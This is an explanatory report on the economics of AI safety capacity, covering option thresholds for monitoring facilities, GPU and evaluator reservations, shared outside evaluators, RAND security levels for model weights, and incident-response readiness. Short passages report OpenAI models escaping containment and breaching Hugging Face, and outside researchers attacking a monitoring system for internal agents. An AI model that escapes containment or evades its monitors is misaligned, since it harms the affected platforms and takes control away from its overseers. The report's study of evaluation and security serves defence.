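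The company should look at the ratio V/F and build when it reaches a threshold. The difference V − F would be the wrong guide, because a large project could pass any fixed difference just by being large. To find the best threshold, take a company that builds once V/F reaches some level C. It then gains (C − 1) × F. The higher C is, the longer the company waits on average, and the more it has to discount the gain. The discounting shrinks the gain in proportion to C^(−β), where β depends on the growth rates and the volatility. The company therefore chooses C to maximise (C − 1) × C^(−β), and the best choice is

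C = β / (β − 1)

where β is the larger root of

½σ²β(β − 1) + (a − b)β − (r − b) = 0

Here a and b are the yearly growth rates of V and F, σ is the volatility of their ratio, and r is the discount rate. With r = 10%, σ = 40% and no growth in value or cost, β is 1.72 and the threshold is 2.38, so the company should build only when the facility is worth at least 2.38 times its cost. If the building cost grows 8% a year, β is 2.12 and the threshold falls to 1.89.

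| Volatility of V/F | Cost falls 5% a year | Cost steady | Cost rises 8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.92 | 1.56 | 1.24 |
| 40% | 2.76 | 2.38 | 1.89 |
| 60% | 3.92 | 3.52 | 2.93 |

The monitoring facility is worth $2.2 million and costs $1.6 million, so its value-to-cost ratio is 1.375. Only one of the nine combinations in the table, low volatility with a rising cost, would justify building now. At 40% volatility and a steady cost, the right to build later is worth about $857,000, compared with $600,000 from building now.

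Waiting in this model may mean never building. When V has no upward trend, the chance that the ratio ever climbs from 1.375 to 2.38 is 1.375/2.38, or 58%. In the other 42% of cases, the need for the facility gradually fades and the company saves its money. The wait is therefore much more open-ended than the "year or two" a manager might cite to defend a delay.

Growing need makes the company build sooner, even though it raises the threshold. If V grows 5% a year and the cost is steady, the threshold rises from 2.38 to 4.11, but V already includes the future growth, so it is much larger for the same level of need today. The company should build once the losses the facility would prevent this year reach about 24 cents per dollar of building cost if need is flat, or about 21 cents if need grows 5% a year.

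The discount rate is a weak point of the model because the threshold is sensitive to it and the rate has to be chosen by judgement. Pindyck notes that finance theory supplies the right rate only if some traded asset moves in step with the project's value, and no share or commodity tracks the need for AI monitoring. With 40% volatility and no growth, the threshold is 3.30 at a discount rate of 5% and 2.04 at 15%.

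Assuming that the company can wait forever also raises the threshold. McDonald and Siegel only outline the case of a fixed deadline. On the last possible day, the company should build if the facility is worth more than it costs, so the threshold falls to 1 by the deadline. A company that knows it will train a dangerous model in 18 months has such a deadline, so it should use 2.38 as an upper limit and accept a lower ratio as the date approaches. Pindyck adds that a firm may have to invest early to stop a competitor from investing first.

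### Harm that cannot be undone

These calculations all treat money as the only thing the company can't get back. Economists first studied irreversibility in cases where the damage was permanent. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed the choice between preserving a piece of land and developing it. Because development can't be undone, preserving the land for now keeps both choices open, which has a value that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits misses. McDonald and Siegel use the example of a canal through the Everglades, the Florida wetlands. The government can build the canal later, but it can't recover the ecosystem once the canal is built.

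In those cases, waiting prevents the harm. For a safety facility, the reverse is often true, because the harm can happen while the company waits. Once thieves have copied a model, the company can't take it back. By waiting, the company keeps its money free but may lose the option of keeping the model secret, or of withdrawing it if it proves dangerous.

Environmental policy involves the same trade-off. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) models when to adopt a policy that has sunk costs and prevents irreversible damage. The sunk costs are a reason to delay, and the irreversible damage is a reason to act early. Which reason is stronger depends on the figures, so a planner can't decide by citing only one of them.

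Suppose that in the facility example, the $200,000 a year covers only ordinary losses, and a theft during the unprotected first year would do a further $20 million of lasting damage. The expected cost of waiting then rises by $20 million times the chance of that theft. Waiting was ahead by $173,000, so a 0.9% chance of the theft is enough to make building now the better choice.

McDonald and Siegel also consider the case where a project's value drops suddenly and permanently to zero, and show that the yearly chance of this adds to the discount rate. If there is a 5% chance each year that thieves steal the AI model before the facility is built, so the facility has nothing to protect, the threshold falls from 2.38 to 2.04. At 20% it is still 1.67.

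The objection therefore affects the decision mainly through the value of the facility, V, rather than the threshold. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a theft that would do $50 million of damage, and the facility would certainly prevent it. At a 10% discount rate, this protection alone is worth about $4.5 million, or 2.84 times the building cost. The threshold, with the 1% added to the discount rate, is 2.29, so the company should build now. A planner who counted only the ordinary losses would wait.

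On the same figures, a facility that would prevent only half of such thefts would be worth about 1.35 times its cost, well below the threshold. The case for building early therefore depends on how likely the facility is to stop the harm. An opponent of early spending could reasonably dispute that estimate, because the likelihood is hard to know for defences that no top-level attacker has tested. A company may also be able to postpone the danger, for example by not training the model until the facility is ready. It would keep both options open but lose the revenue from an earlier release.

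### When the two models disagree

Under the plain purchase rule, with a 0.5 chance of high need and assuming no resale value, the company should commit to the monitoring facility now only if λ is above 2. The threshold from the options calculation was 1.125. For price rises between these two values, the company should wait under the plain rule but build under the options model.

The gap comes from what the plain rule leaves out. An early facility prevents $200,000 of losses this year, and even if the need turns out to be low it goes on to prevent losses worth $1 million in today's money. The planner can enter the first figure as a reduction in the early price, from $1.6 million to $1.4 million, and the second as the resale value. The rule becomes

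0.5 > (1.4 − 1.0) / (1.6λ − 1.0)

which is true when λ is above 1.125, exactly as in the options calculation.

The same correction explains why buying early can be right even when λ is below 1, which the plain rule never recommends if late supply is certain. If the low-need case is $140,000 a year, building now is the better choice at λ = 0.91, because the facility is useful in the meantime and loses little if the need stays low.

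The two models also differ when late capacity is expensive. In the two-stage model, the company must pay the late price or a shortfall cost, but in the options model it can go without the capacity. With the facility's original figures, it would do so if building next year cost more than $3 million in today's money. The two-stage assumption is right for tests that the law requires before a release, but a company can go without a facility whose benefit is a sum of avoided losses.

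The continuous model also lets the company decide at many dates, while the two-stage model has a single later date when everything becomes known. Suppose a facility is worth 1.5 times its cost, the company needs it today, and the building cost is rising 15% a year against a discount rate of 10%. Under the two-stage rule, need is certain and λ is above 1, so the company should buy. At 40% volatility, the continuous model's threshold is 1.61, so the company should wait, because the facility's value may still collapse. The planner has to judge whether the need could disappear. If it could, the two-stage calculation should include that scenario. If it couldn't, 40% volatility is too high for the continuous model.

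## Evaluation capacity: standing staff, reserved compute and purchases on demand

A company that keeps releasing models will always need some testing, but the amount varies during the year. The team in the worked example tests five models a year, and each model takes 30 GPUs for four weeks. Between releases, the team still has to check updates, build new tests and examine models used internally. The demand scenarios left out this routine work. Suppose it keeps 20 GPUs busy for 90% of the year. An urgent release could also leave only six days for one model's tests, which would then take 139 GPUs, 109 more than the usual 30.

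| Layer | Extra GPUs | Share of the year | Contract for compute | Contract for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady base | 20 | 90% | One-year reservation | Employees |
| Likely peak | 30 | 38% (20 weeks) | On demand, or blocks booked for known release dates | Employees moved from routine work, plus outside evaluators on retainer |
| Rare surge | 109 | 1.6% (six days) | On demand, perhaps with paid priority access | Outside evaluators on retainer who already know the systems |

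A retainer is a regular fee that gives the buyer first call on an outside evaluator's time.

### The reservation rule

A reserved GPU costs r for every hour of the contract, whether or not the team uses it. A GPU rented on demand costs d, but only for the hours in use. If the team would use the GPU for a share u of the contract's H hours, reserving costs rH and renting on demand costs udH. Reserving is cheaper when

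u > r / d

At illustrative prices of $2.20 per GPU-hour reserved and $3.40 on demand, r/d is 0.647, so the team should reserve a GPU if it will use it for more than about 65% of hours. This is the two-stage purchase rule with λ = 3.40/2.20 = 1.55 and the share of hours the GPU is used replacing the probability of need.

The team should apply the rule to each layer separately. The best plan reserves the 20 base GPUs and rents the 30 peak GPUs on demand, for $728,000 a year. Reserving all 50 would cost $964,000. A planner who looked only at the 50 GPUs' average utilization of 59% would reserve none and pay $879,000.

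The peak GPUs would be worth reserving all year only if the team used them for at least 34 weeks. Even in the largest demand scenario, evaluating eight models at four weeks each would use them for only 32 weeks.

Having another use for idle hours can lower the threshold, as resale does in the two-stage rule. The peak GPUs are worth reserving once an idle hour is worth more than about $1.45. A developer can lend idle GPUs to its training teams, but an independent evaluator may have nothing else to run on them, so the two could sensibly reserve different amounts for the same tests.

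The other is the risk that on-demand GPUs sell out, as they did in early 2026. If each hour the team can't get costs it $15, as in the earlier example, a 20% chance of finding no GPUs raises the effective on-demand price to $5.72, and reserving the peak GPUs then costs about the same as renting them on demand.

Some cloud companies also sell blocks of GPU time for future dates. The cost of each hour used depends on how much of the block the team uses, so a block suits a release with a firm date. If a release slips by one week, a quarter of a four-week block goes unused. At an illustrative block price of $2.80 per GPU-hour, that raises the cost of each hour used to $3.73, more than the on-demand price.

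### Paying to stay ready

Reserving the 109 surge GPUs all year would cost $2.1 million, while the one-week delay this would avoid might cost the company $300,000. But relying on whatever GPUs are available that week is risky, so the team could instead pay a smaller fee for priority access.

Zhou, Zhang and Peng (2026), in *Dynamic Cloud Service-Capacity Deployment with Costly Response Readiness*, model this choice for a company that has just launched an AI product and doesn't know how much traffic to expect. At each review the company decides how much capacity to add and whether to pay a readiness cost, k, for things like priority access, engineers on standby and pre-approved budgets. If it stops paying, it can't add capacity quickly again during the launch period. It therefore has four options:

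- Exit: add nothing and stop paying.
- Standby: add nothing but keep paying.
- Terminal Response: add capacity, then stop paying.
- Sustained Response: add capacity and keep paying.

The company compares its lowest expected future cost if it stays ready, excluding this period's k, with its lowest expected future cost if it doesn't. Both figures include the cost of new capacity, idle capacity and unmet demand. The company should pay k when staying ready saves more than k. A higher k this period makes the company less likely to stay ready, but it doesn't change how much capacity to add under either choice.

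Suppose a cloud company guarantees the testing team its surge GPUs for $5,000 a month. In a month with a 10% chance of a rushed release and a 30% chance that on-demand GPUs are sold out, the guarantee avoids an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.3 × $300,000 = $9,000, so the team should buy it. If the chance of a rushed release is 2%, the expected loss is $1,800, and the team should let the guarantee lapse if it can sign up again before the next release.

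Zhou and colleagues tested their method on 120 simulated launches and on 500 seven-day stretches of real traffic from Microsoft Azure's OpenAI service. In the simulation, it cost 65% less than fixing capacity at launch and 7.9% less than staying ready to change capacity throughout. On the Azure data, the savings were 33% and 3.2%. Most of the savings therefore came from being able to change capacity, and a team that stays ready all the time may lose little.

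A plan with one chance to add capacity, on a fixed date, did much worse. In the simulation it cost almost as much as never responding, and on the Azure data it cost 23% more than the authors' method. This is partly because the authors assume that a quarter of all capacity lapses between reviews. Still, a team that uses the two-stage model should probably rerun it before each release instead of once a year.

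The costs in both experiments are normalised figures for serving customers, so the percentages won't apply exactly to testing. The model also assumes that new capacity works as soon as the company orders it, which is roughly true of cloud GPUs when they are available but not of new staff.

### Why people need a separate calculation

The reservation rule can also apply to staff, with adjustments for training and turnover. At the earlier rates of $100 an hour for an employee and $240 for a contractor, a team should hire an evaluator who will be busy more than 42% of the time. But a new evaluator may need months of training. If training takes an illustrative six months and the evaluator stays for three years, the team pays for 36 months and gets 30 useful ones. Each useful hour then costs $120, and the threshold rises to 50%. If the evaluator leaves after 18 months, the threshold is 63%.

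Lead time is a bigger problem than idle hours, which evaluators can fill by building tests. If recruiting takes three months and training six, a team that wants an extra evaluator in June has to advertise the job the previous September. The contractor price is also useful only if a suitable contractor is available. Few people can test a frontier model and also know the company's systems, and they may all be busy at the same time.

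AI agents can do some evaluation work at short notice. After OpenAI's models escaped containment in July 2026 and breached the developer platform Hugging Face, three outside researchers investigated. They had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Their report rated the agents' judgement and reliability as significantly worse than those of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. A team that plans to cover a surge with agents should therefore set aside experienced people to check the agents' work.

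### Autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge on 12 September (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). By 15 October, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to Anthropic's internal systems (Reuters, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot.

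Nobody could have recruited and trained these teams in the few weeks after the pledges, so the evaluators had to draw largely on people they already had. The six people at Anthropic are equivalent to about a quarter of the 25 technical staff METR lists on its website.

The organisations had started growing before the pledges. On 14 August METR reported that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. Its contributions in 2024 totalled $13.6 million, according to CNBC (2026), citing METR's tax filing. The increase is probably smaller than it looks, because donors may pay commitments over several years. For example, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from one initiative in October 2024, more than the total contributions METR reported for that year.

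Vals AI, a for-profit startup that tests how models perform on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, its chief executive told CNBC. Epoch AI, a research institute that also builds benchmarks, received $22.7 million in general support in October, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. In July it had received a separate $600,000 for computing, enough to reserve about 31 GPUs for a year at $2.20 per GPU-hour.

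Even with more money, the teams are small for the job. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He compared them with the resident examiner teams at large banks, and expected six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Narrow jobs need fewer people. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A company can reasonably buy work like that on demand if it has already agreed on the terms.

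Negotiating terms with outside reviewers also takes time. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. OpenAI announced its agreements nine weeks after Altman's pledge. A company that wants outside help at short notice should sign a retainer in advance that sets the terms for access, redactions and publication.

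Embedded evaluators may also make demand for testing steadier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. If companies accept this argument, they will move some testing from the weeks before a release to the months of training and internal use. That would raise baseline demand and lower the peak, so more of the work would justify permanent staff and year-long compute reservations.

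### Sharing evaluators

Organisations whose peaks fall at different times can share capacity. Sharing evaluators helps more than sharing GPUs, where the gain is small because cloud companies already spread their chips over many customers.

Suppose five developers each need a six-person outside team in 20% of months, independently of each other. At 2,000 hours per person, a standing team costs $1.2 million a year, which is 42% of the $2.88 million that the same team would cost for a year at contractor rates. A standing team therefore saves money only if it is needed in more than 42% of months. No developer needs a team that often, but at least one of the five needs one in 67% of months (1 − 0.8⁵), so they should share a standing team.

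| Plan for the five developers | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|
| Contractors only | $2.88 million |
| One shared team, contractors for the rest | $2.14 million |
| Two shared teams, contractors for the rest | $2.59 million |

The second shared team is busy in only 26% of months, so price alone doesn't justify keeping it. If contractors may be unavailable, the team is worth keeping once each missing hour of an evaluator's time costs more than about $380.

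The example depends heavily on the developers' peaks in demand being independent. Suppose that in one month out of ten, a new law or a public scandal makes all five developers need a team at once, and that in other months each has an 11% chance of needing one. Each developer still needs a team 20% of the time on average, but the saving from one shared team falls from $736,000 to $242,000 a year, and three shared teams would be too few in 10% of months instead of 0.7%. Demand peaked together in autumn 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI wanted evaluators at the same time and both chose METR.

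### Reusing tests and results

Many organisations can use the same test suite without using it up, so its fixed costs are worth sharing even when they all need it at once. If five organisations split the $960,000 human baseline from the earlier example, each pays $192,000. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tried a version of this by running their own safety tests on each other's public models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*.

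MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a way to meet the usual objection to sharing a suite, which is that doing so exposes its questions. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini on AILuminate, a shared safety suite. After both sides approved the code, the encrypted questions and the encrypted model entered a sealed computing environment, so Google never saw the questions and AVERI never saw the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. AVERI reported to Google in confidence and nobody published a safety score, so other organisations can reuse the method but not the result.

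Published evaluation results soon go out of date. By the time Anthropic and OpenAI reported on each other's models, both had released newer ones. A company that builds on someone else's model can use a published evaluation to skip tests of the exact version evaluated, but should keep its own capacity to test whatever it has changed, such as the tools the model can use. METR publishes summaries of its tests before release, including one for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

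### What sharing does to independence

An evaluator that serves five developers depends on five clients, all of whom may dislike a harsh report. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in the CNBC article whether an auditor who published one would lose business. METR avoids part of the problem by taking no money from AI companies, though it uses a lot of free access to their models. Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, but has said that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

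The developers also control much of what evaluators see and publish. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons such as security or intellectual property, and it selects the staff Apollo may interview. Apollo can publish the conditions it worked under, and OpenAI cannot demand redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators but concludes that they fall short of Altman's pledge. At Anthropic, evaluators with the lowest of three levels of access need the company's approval to publish, while METR does not. These terms affect savings as well as independence, because others cannot reuse a result that the developer keeps private.

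Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that each leading company pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million, into a common fund that would choose and pay the evaluators. They cite Arthur Andersen, the auditor that overlooked signs of fraud at Enron while earning millions in consulting fees from it. They also want evaluators who work with a single company to rotate after a set period. Rotation would protect independence, but new people would have to learn the company's systems each time.

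Even with a common fund, a single shared evaluator could have a blind spot and miss the same problem at every company. A second evaluator would help, and the pooled example gives a rough price for it. Keeping two shared teams, run by separate organisations, costs $443,000 a year more than keeping one, or about $89,000 per developer, but $293,000 a year less than hiring contractors separately. If demand rises everywhere at once, as in the second version of the example, two teams cost more than contractors. The extra money would then buy independence and a better chance of having anyone available at all.

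## Secure compute: paying early for the parts that cannot be added later

A team that has agreed terms in advance can sometimes get evaluators and GPUs within weeks, but some parts of a secure data centre take longer. Shielding a room is cheap during design, but may require emptying the room and opening up the walls once the racks are running. The buyer therefore needs to know how late each part can be added cheaply, and which attackers the finished site has to stop.

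### The five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with about 30 security and AI experts to define five security levels. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker that a system should withstand, and it includes all the protections of the levels below.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
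|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people able to reach the weights, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
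| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The wording is weaker for SL5, the highest level. Systems at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop their attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve, partly because some of the necessary products didn't exist, and thought that labs would probably need help from national security agencies. SecurityWeek, covering the report, wrote that deploying the necessary measures could take five years.

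The leading labs are still well short of the required security level. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that its security could not counter sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced techniques, and said that no leading developer had reached the required level (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, 2026).

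Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force behind the SL5 draft, estimated in May 2025 that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 (Thiergart (2025), in *Security*). If both estimates are right, the labs have gained at most one level in about 18 months. At that pace they would reach SL5 around the end of 2029 at the earliest. They will probably take longer, because RAND found that cost and effort rise steeply with each level.

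### What has to start early

Thiergart and colleagues want labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to, but they don't ask labs to run SL5 sites today. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, an earlier description of the project by the Institute for Security and Technology, gave the activation target as three to six months. This ability is a real option. A company usually keeps such an option open by holding on to its money, but a lab loses this one unless it spends some money early.

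The draft is mainly for a lab that is close to automating AI research. The lab sets the capability threshold above which a model needs SL5 protection, so it has some control over when the need arises. The first version covers only what a lab must plan years ahead.

| Part | What the draft asks for | Last cheap moment |
|---|---|---|
| Building | A sealed, shielded room inside further layers of fences and controlled areas | Before the company settles the site and layout |
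| Cables between buildings | Hardened conduit with alarms, even for encrypted traffic | Before construction |
| Racks | Cabinets that cut escaping radio signals by 100 decibels | Before the company orders the servers |
| AI chips | A built-in identity key, memory that the host computer can't read, encrypted links between chips | Before the chip design goes to the factory |
| Staff | Background checks graded in five tiers, repeated every 13 months for the top tier | Before anyone needs access |

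A cut of 100 decibels leaves one ten-billionth of a signal's power. The cabinets are a second barrier inside an already shielded room, and Thiergart and colleagues want them only for the systems that process protected models.

Chips are the hardest item for a single buyer to control. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's processor for some of their memory protection, and Nvidia's security claims don't cover physical attacks. A lab can ask for stronger protection, but only while the vendor is still designing the chip. A smaller organisation probably can't influence the design. It can require the security features in its purchase contracts or, as the draft suggests, run only bundles of operations that it has checked for leaks. Checking the bundles avoids waiting for a vendor but may complicate the buyer's own software.

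Staffing a secure room takes longer than it looks. Because of the two-person rule, keeping the room open around the clock takes at least nine vetted employees. The top two tiers also require interviews with the candidate and referees. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that even this private vetting is enough against a state, and suggest that labs may need the government's help.

The six-month target can be met only if the slow parts are already in place. For example, if a site takes two years to build, a lab that wants it ready at the start of 2029 has to order it about now.

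### What can wait

RAND's press release for its 2024 report lists seven measures that labs could complete within a year. They include keeping all copies of the model weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access to the weights, hiring outsiders to test the defences by attacking them, and using confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside protected hardware. Labs don't need to commit to these measures years ahead, but most should take them now anyway because they also protect against ordinary criminals and insiders.

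Operating rules can wait until the day of activation, because a company can start enforcing the ban on wireless devices, or stop staff from writing code interactively beside the weights, without new construction. RAND generally advises completing one security level before paying for the next. But it advises a company that has to climb several levels in a few years to start the slow measures of the higher levels in parallel.

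Some purchases include parts that must be bought now, even if the rest can wait. Thiergart and colleagues' design keeps protected weights in isolated network segments, each inside a single building, and uses hardware to cap the speed at which data can leave. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes. A thief could copy them over a 10-gigabit-per-second link in about 27 minutes. With a cap of 0.5 megabits per second, copying them would take about a year, but the link could still carry roughly 15,000 tokens of the model's answers every second.

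The company can choose the exact cap late, but it has to decide much earlier whether to train in one place, because training a single model across several sites moves far more data than the cap allows. The draft's fallback is to carry encrypted drives between buildings, which Thiergart and colleagues admit may make training across sites infeasible. Some of RAND's experts thought caps were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to that work.

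### Building in or retrofitting

Nobody seems to have published the cost of upgrading a finished AI data centre to SL5. According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on input from 21 experts, building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only way to get it. In TIME's *Exclusive Report*, Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI warned that dozens of sites could become "stranded assets that can't be retrofitted" to the necessary level. Sella Nevo, who worked on RAND's 2024 report, expects full-scale SL5 facilities to need tens of billions of dollars, and wants the US government to study which existing sites it could upgrade (Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*).

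The figures in the following case are therefore illustrative. A company is designing a data centre, and building in the slow features would add $8 million. If it leaves them out and turns out to need them, it will finish and pay for a retrofit two years from now. The retrofit would cost $40 million at today's prices, but building prices are rising 10% a year. At a discount rate of 8%, the bill in today's money is

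$40 million × (1.10 / 1.08)² = $41.5 million

Building in is cheaper on average if the chance of need is above 8 / 41.5, or about 19%. Price growth hardly matters, because it adds only $1.5 million to the later bill, while the extra difficulty of working in a finished building adds $32 million. A contractor's quote for the retrofit is therefore more useful to a planner than a detailed forecast of construction prices.

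The calculation so far leaves out the two years without protection. Suppose that if the need is real, those years would add an expected cost of $60 million in today's money, for example from a 12% chance of a theft that does $500 million of damage. Building in is then cheaper if the chance of need is above 8 / (41.5 + 60), or about 8%.

The built-in features may also turn out to be the wrong ones, in which case the company has to retrofit anyway and the $8 million is wasted. An even chance of this doubles the threshold.

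| Retrofit cost at today's prices | Threshold, counting only the bill | Threshold, with the $60 million loss | Threshold, with the loss and a 50% chance of wrong features |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16 million | 48% | 10% | 21% |
| $40 million | 19% | 8% | 16% |
| $80 million | 10% | 6% | 11% |

If the company counts only the bill, whether to pay early depends heavily on the retrofit cost, which nobody knows well. If it also counts the loss, a fivefold change in the retrofit cost moves the threshold for paying early by only about five percentage points, so the estimate of the loss deserves more of the planner's attention.

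The decision also depends on whose losses the planner counts. Nevo points out that a company bears only a fraction of the harm when a foreign state steals or tampers with its model, and that it falls behind its rivals if it alone spends heavily on security. If the loss to everyone were $600 million instead of $60 million, building the security in from the start would be worthwhile at a 1.2% chance of needing it. A company and a government could therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether to pay for it, which is a good argument for public funding.

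A cheaper plan is to prepare the building without finishing it. Suppose $2 million buys stronger floors, empty cable routes and space for guarded entrances. A later upgrade would then take six months and cost $25 million at today's prices, and the company would lose $15 million while unprotected instead of $60 million. With p as the chance of need, the expected costs in millions are

- build in now: 8
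- prepare now, upgrade if needed: 2 + 40.2p
- do nothing, retrofit if needed: 101.5p

Preparing is cheapest when the chance of need is between about 3% and 15%. At 10%, it costs $6.0 million on average, compared with $8 million for building everything in and $10.2 million for doing nothing. Above 15% the company should build everything in.

### The case against building early

Some of the least settled requirements have the longest lead times. Thiergart and colleagues haven't decided whether the weights need a separate rack, room or building, or whether the racks need the full 100 decibels. They also ask whether a company gets any real assurance from accrediting its own room. The draft American guidance doesn't help, because *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) leaves buildings for later. The Foundation for American Innovation found that the standards already in common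 use weren't designed for AI training.

Assuming a 50% chance that the features will be wrong is therefore not absurd, but that risk is a stronger argument against some purchases than others. Spare floor space and empty cable routes would be useful under almost any final standard, while a cabinet built to a particular shielding specification might not be. The company should also decide which threats the site must guard against before it commissions a design, because under the draft, a site that only has to prevent theft follows a different subset of the government's building rules from one that must also withstand sabotage.

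Security also slows research. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official quoted in the Free Press Journal, said better protection would require the labs to isolate their systems, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict what employees can see. Thiergart, who wants SL5, said in her 2025 talk that the strict compartments of government secrecy programmes would reduce productivity too much to be practical, that US clearances are too slow for the industry, and that few leading engineers would move to the desert to work beside a data centre. Among RAND's experts, the most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that would reduce productivity and collaboration the most.

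This objection applies much less to building a shielded room than to enforcing the restrictions inside it. The room doesn't slow anybody down until the company enforces those restrictions, which is why Nevo argues that developing the tools for SL5 doesn't in itself delay AI progress. If the company did have to enforce them from the start, at an illustrative $3 million a year in lost research, the two years before the need became clear would add $5.8 million to the cost of building early. The threshold would rise from 19% to 33% counting only the bill, or from 8% to 14% counting the loss as well.

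Waiting to secure compute can also slow research. Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and tightened limits on the computers it uses for development, according to the Israeli news site Ynet.

A more basic doubt is whether the protection would work. RAND's experts disagreed about this more than about anything at the lower levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others said no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If either view is right, the $8 million would bring no benefit. A planner who gives each view a 20% chance of being right should multiply the benefit of building in the protection by 0.6, which raises the 8% threshold to about 13%.

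Securing a data centre can protect the weights from an expensive training run, but not the algorithmic ideas behind them if researchers discuss those ideas at home. Thiergart notes that an important idea may be only a couple of lines of code, so limiting data transfer rates would not stop it from leaking. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues conclude in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that protecting such ideas from the most capable states could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of those measures might take years to prepare.

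### A smaller site first

A lab can start with something smaller than a full-size SL5 data centre. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a design for a site used only for inference (running trained models). The design strictly separates the parts of the system and connects some of them through data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. Engineers include as few features as possible and check the most critical components with mathematical proofs. RAND says such sites would meet SL5 and could be built today with proven technologies.

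Two years earlier RAND had called SL5 impossible. The new design probably looks achievable because the site is so restricted, with few connections to the outside, fixed software and few people allowed in. RAND accepts that these constraints make it unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects. The technologies are proven but the complete site is not, and RAND urges organisations to begin detailed design and prototypes.

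Another limit is that models are trained elsewhere, so the secure site protects a model only if nobody stole the weights during training and the lab then deletes every other copy. A company that wants to serve millions of customers from the same model would have to keep copies in ordinary data centres, where they would be no better protected than before.

Nevo recommends a sequence that suits a buyer who is unsure of the need. The government would study feasibility, then fund small sites that run models but don't train them, and only then build at full scale. The small sites would train staff and expose design faults while mistakes still cost little. In an emergency, they could also house a model found after training to be too dangerous to leave where it is. The funder could stop after either of the first two steps, having spent a tiny fraction of the tens of billions that full-scale facilities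 would cost.

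## Incident-response tooling: paying for readiness before the event

A company can often predict when it will need a secure site, because it decides when to train a dangerous model. It can't predict incidents such as the theft, misuse or failure of an AI system in the same way, and a tool ordered on the day usually arrives after the damage is done. In the two-stage model, a company can buy nothing late for some parts of its response and only a little for others, so it can make up little or none of any shortfall in its early purchase.

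Readiness resembles insurance in that the company pays every year and in most years sees no benefit. But insurance pays out after a loss, while a prepared team reduces the loss, including the part that falls on users and bystanders, so a company may sensibly buy both.

### What a company can still buy on the day

| Part | Can the company buy it after the incident begins? | What it has to pay for early |
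|---|---|---|
| Logs | No, not for the period before the incident | Storage and rules on how long to keep records |
| Access revocation | Partly | Tested shut-off switches, saved earlier versions of the model, a named person who may use them |
| Forensic staff | Yes, if anyone is free | A retainer with agreed terms of access |
| Reporting procedures | Partly, while the legal deadline runs | A draft report and a list of whom to call |
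| Rehearsals | No | Staff time for exercises |

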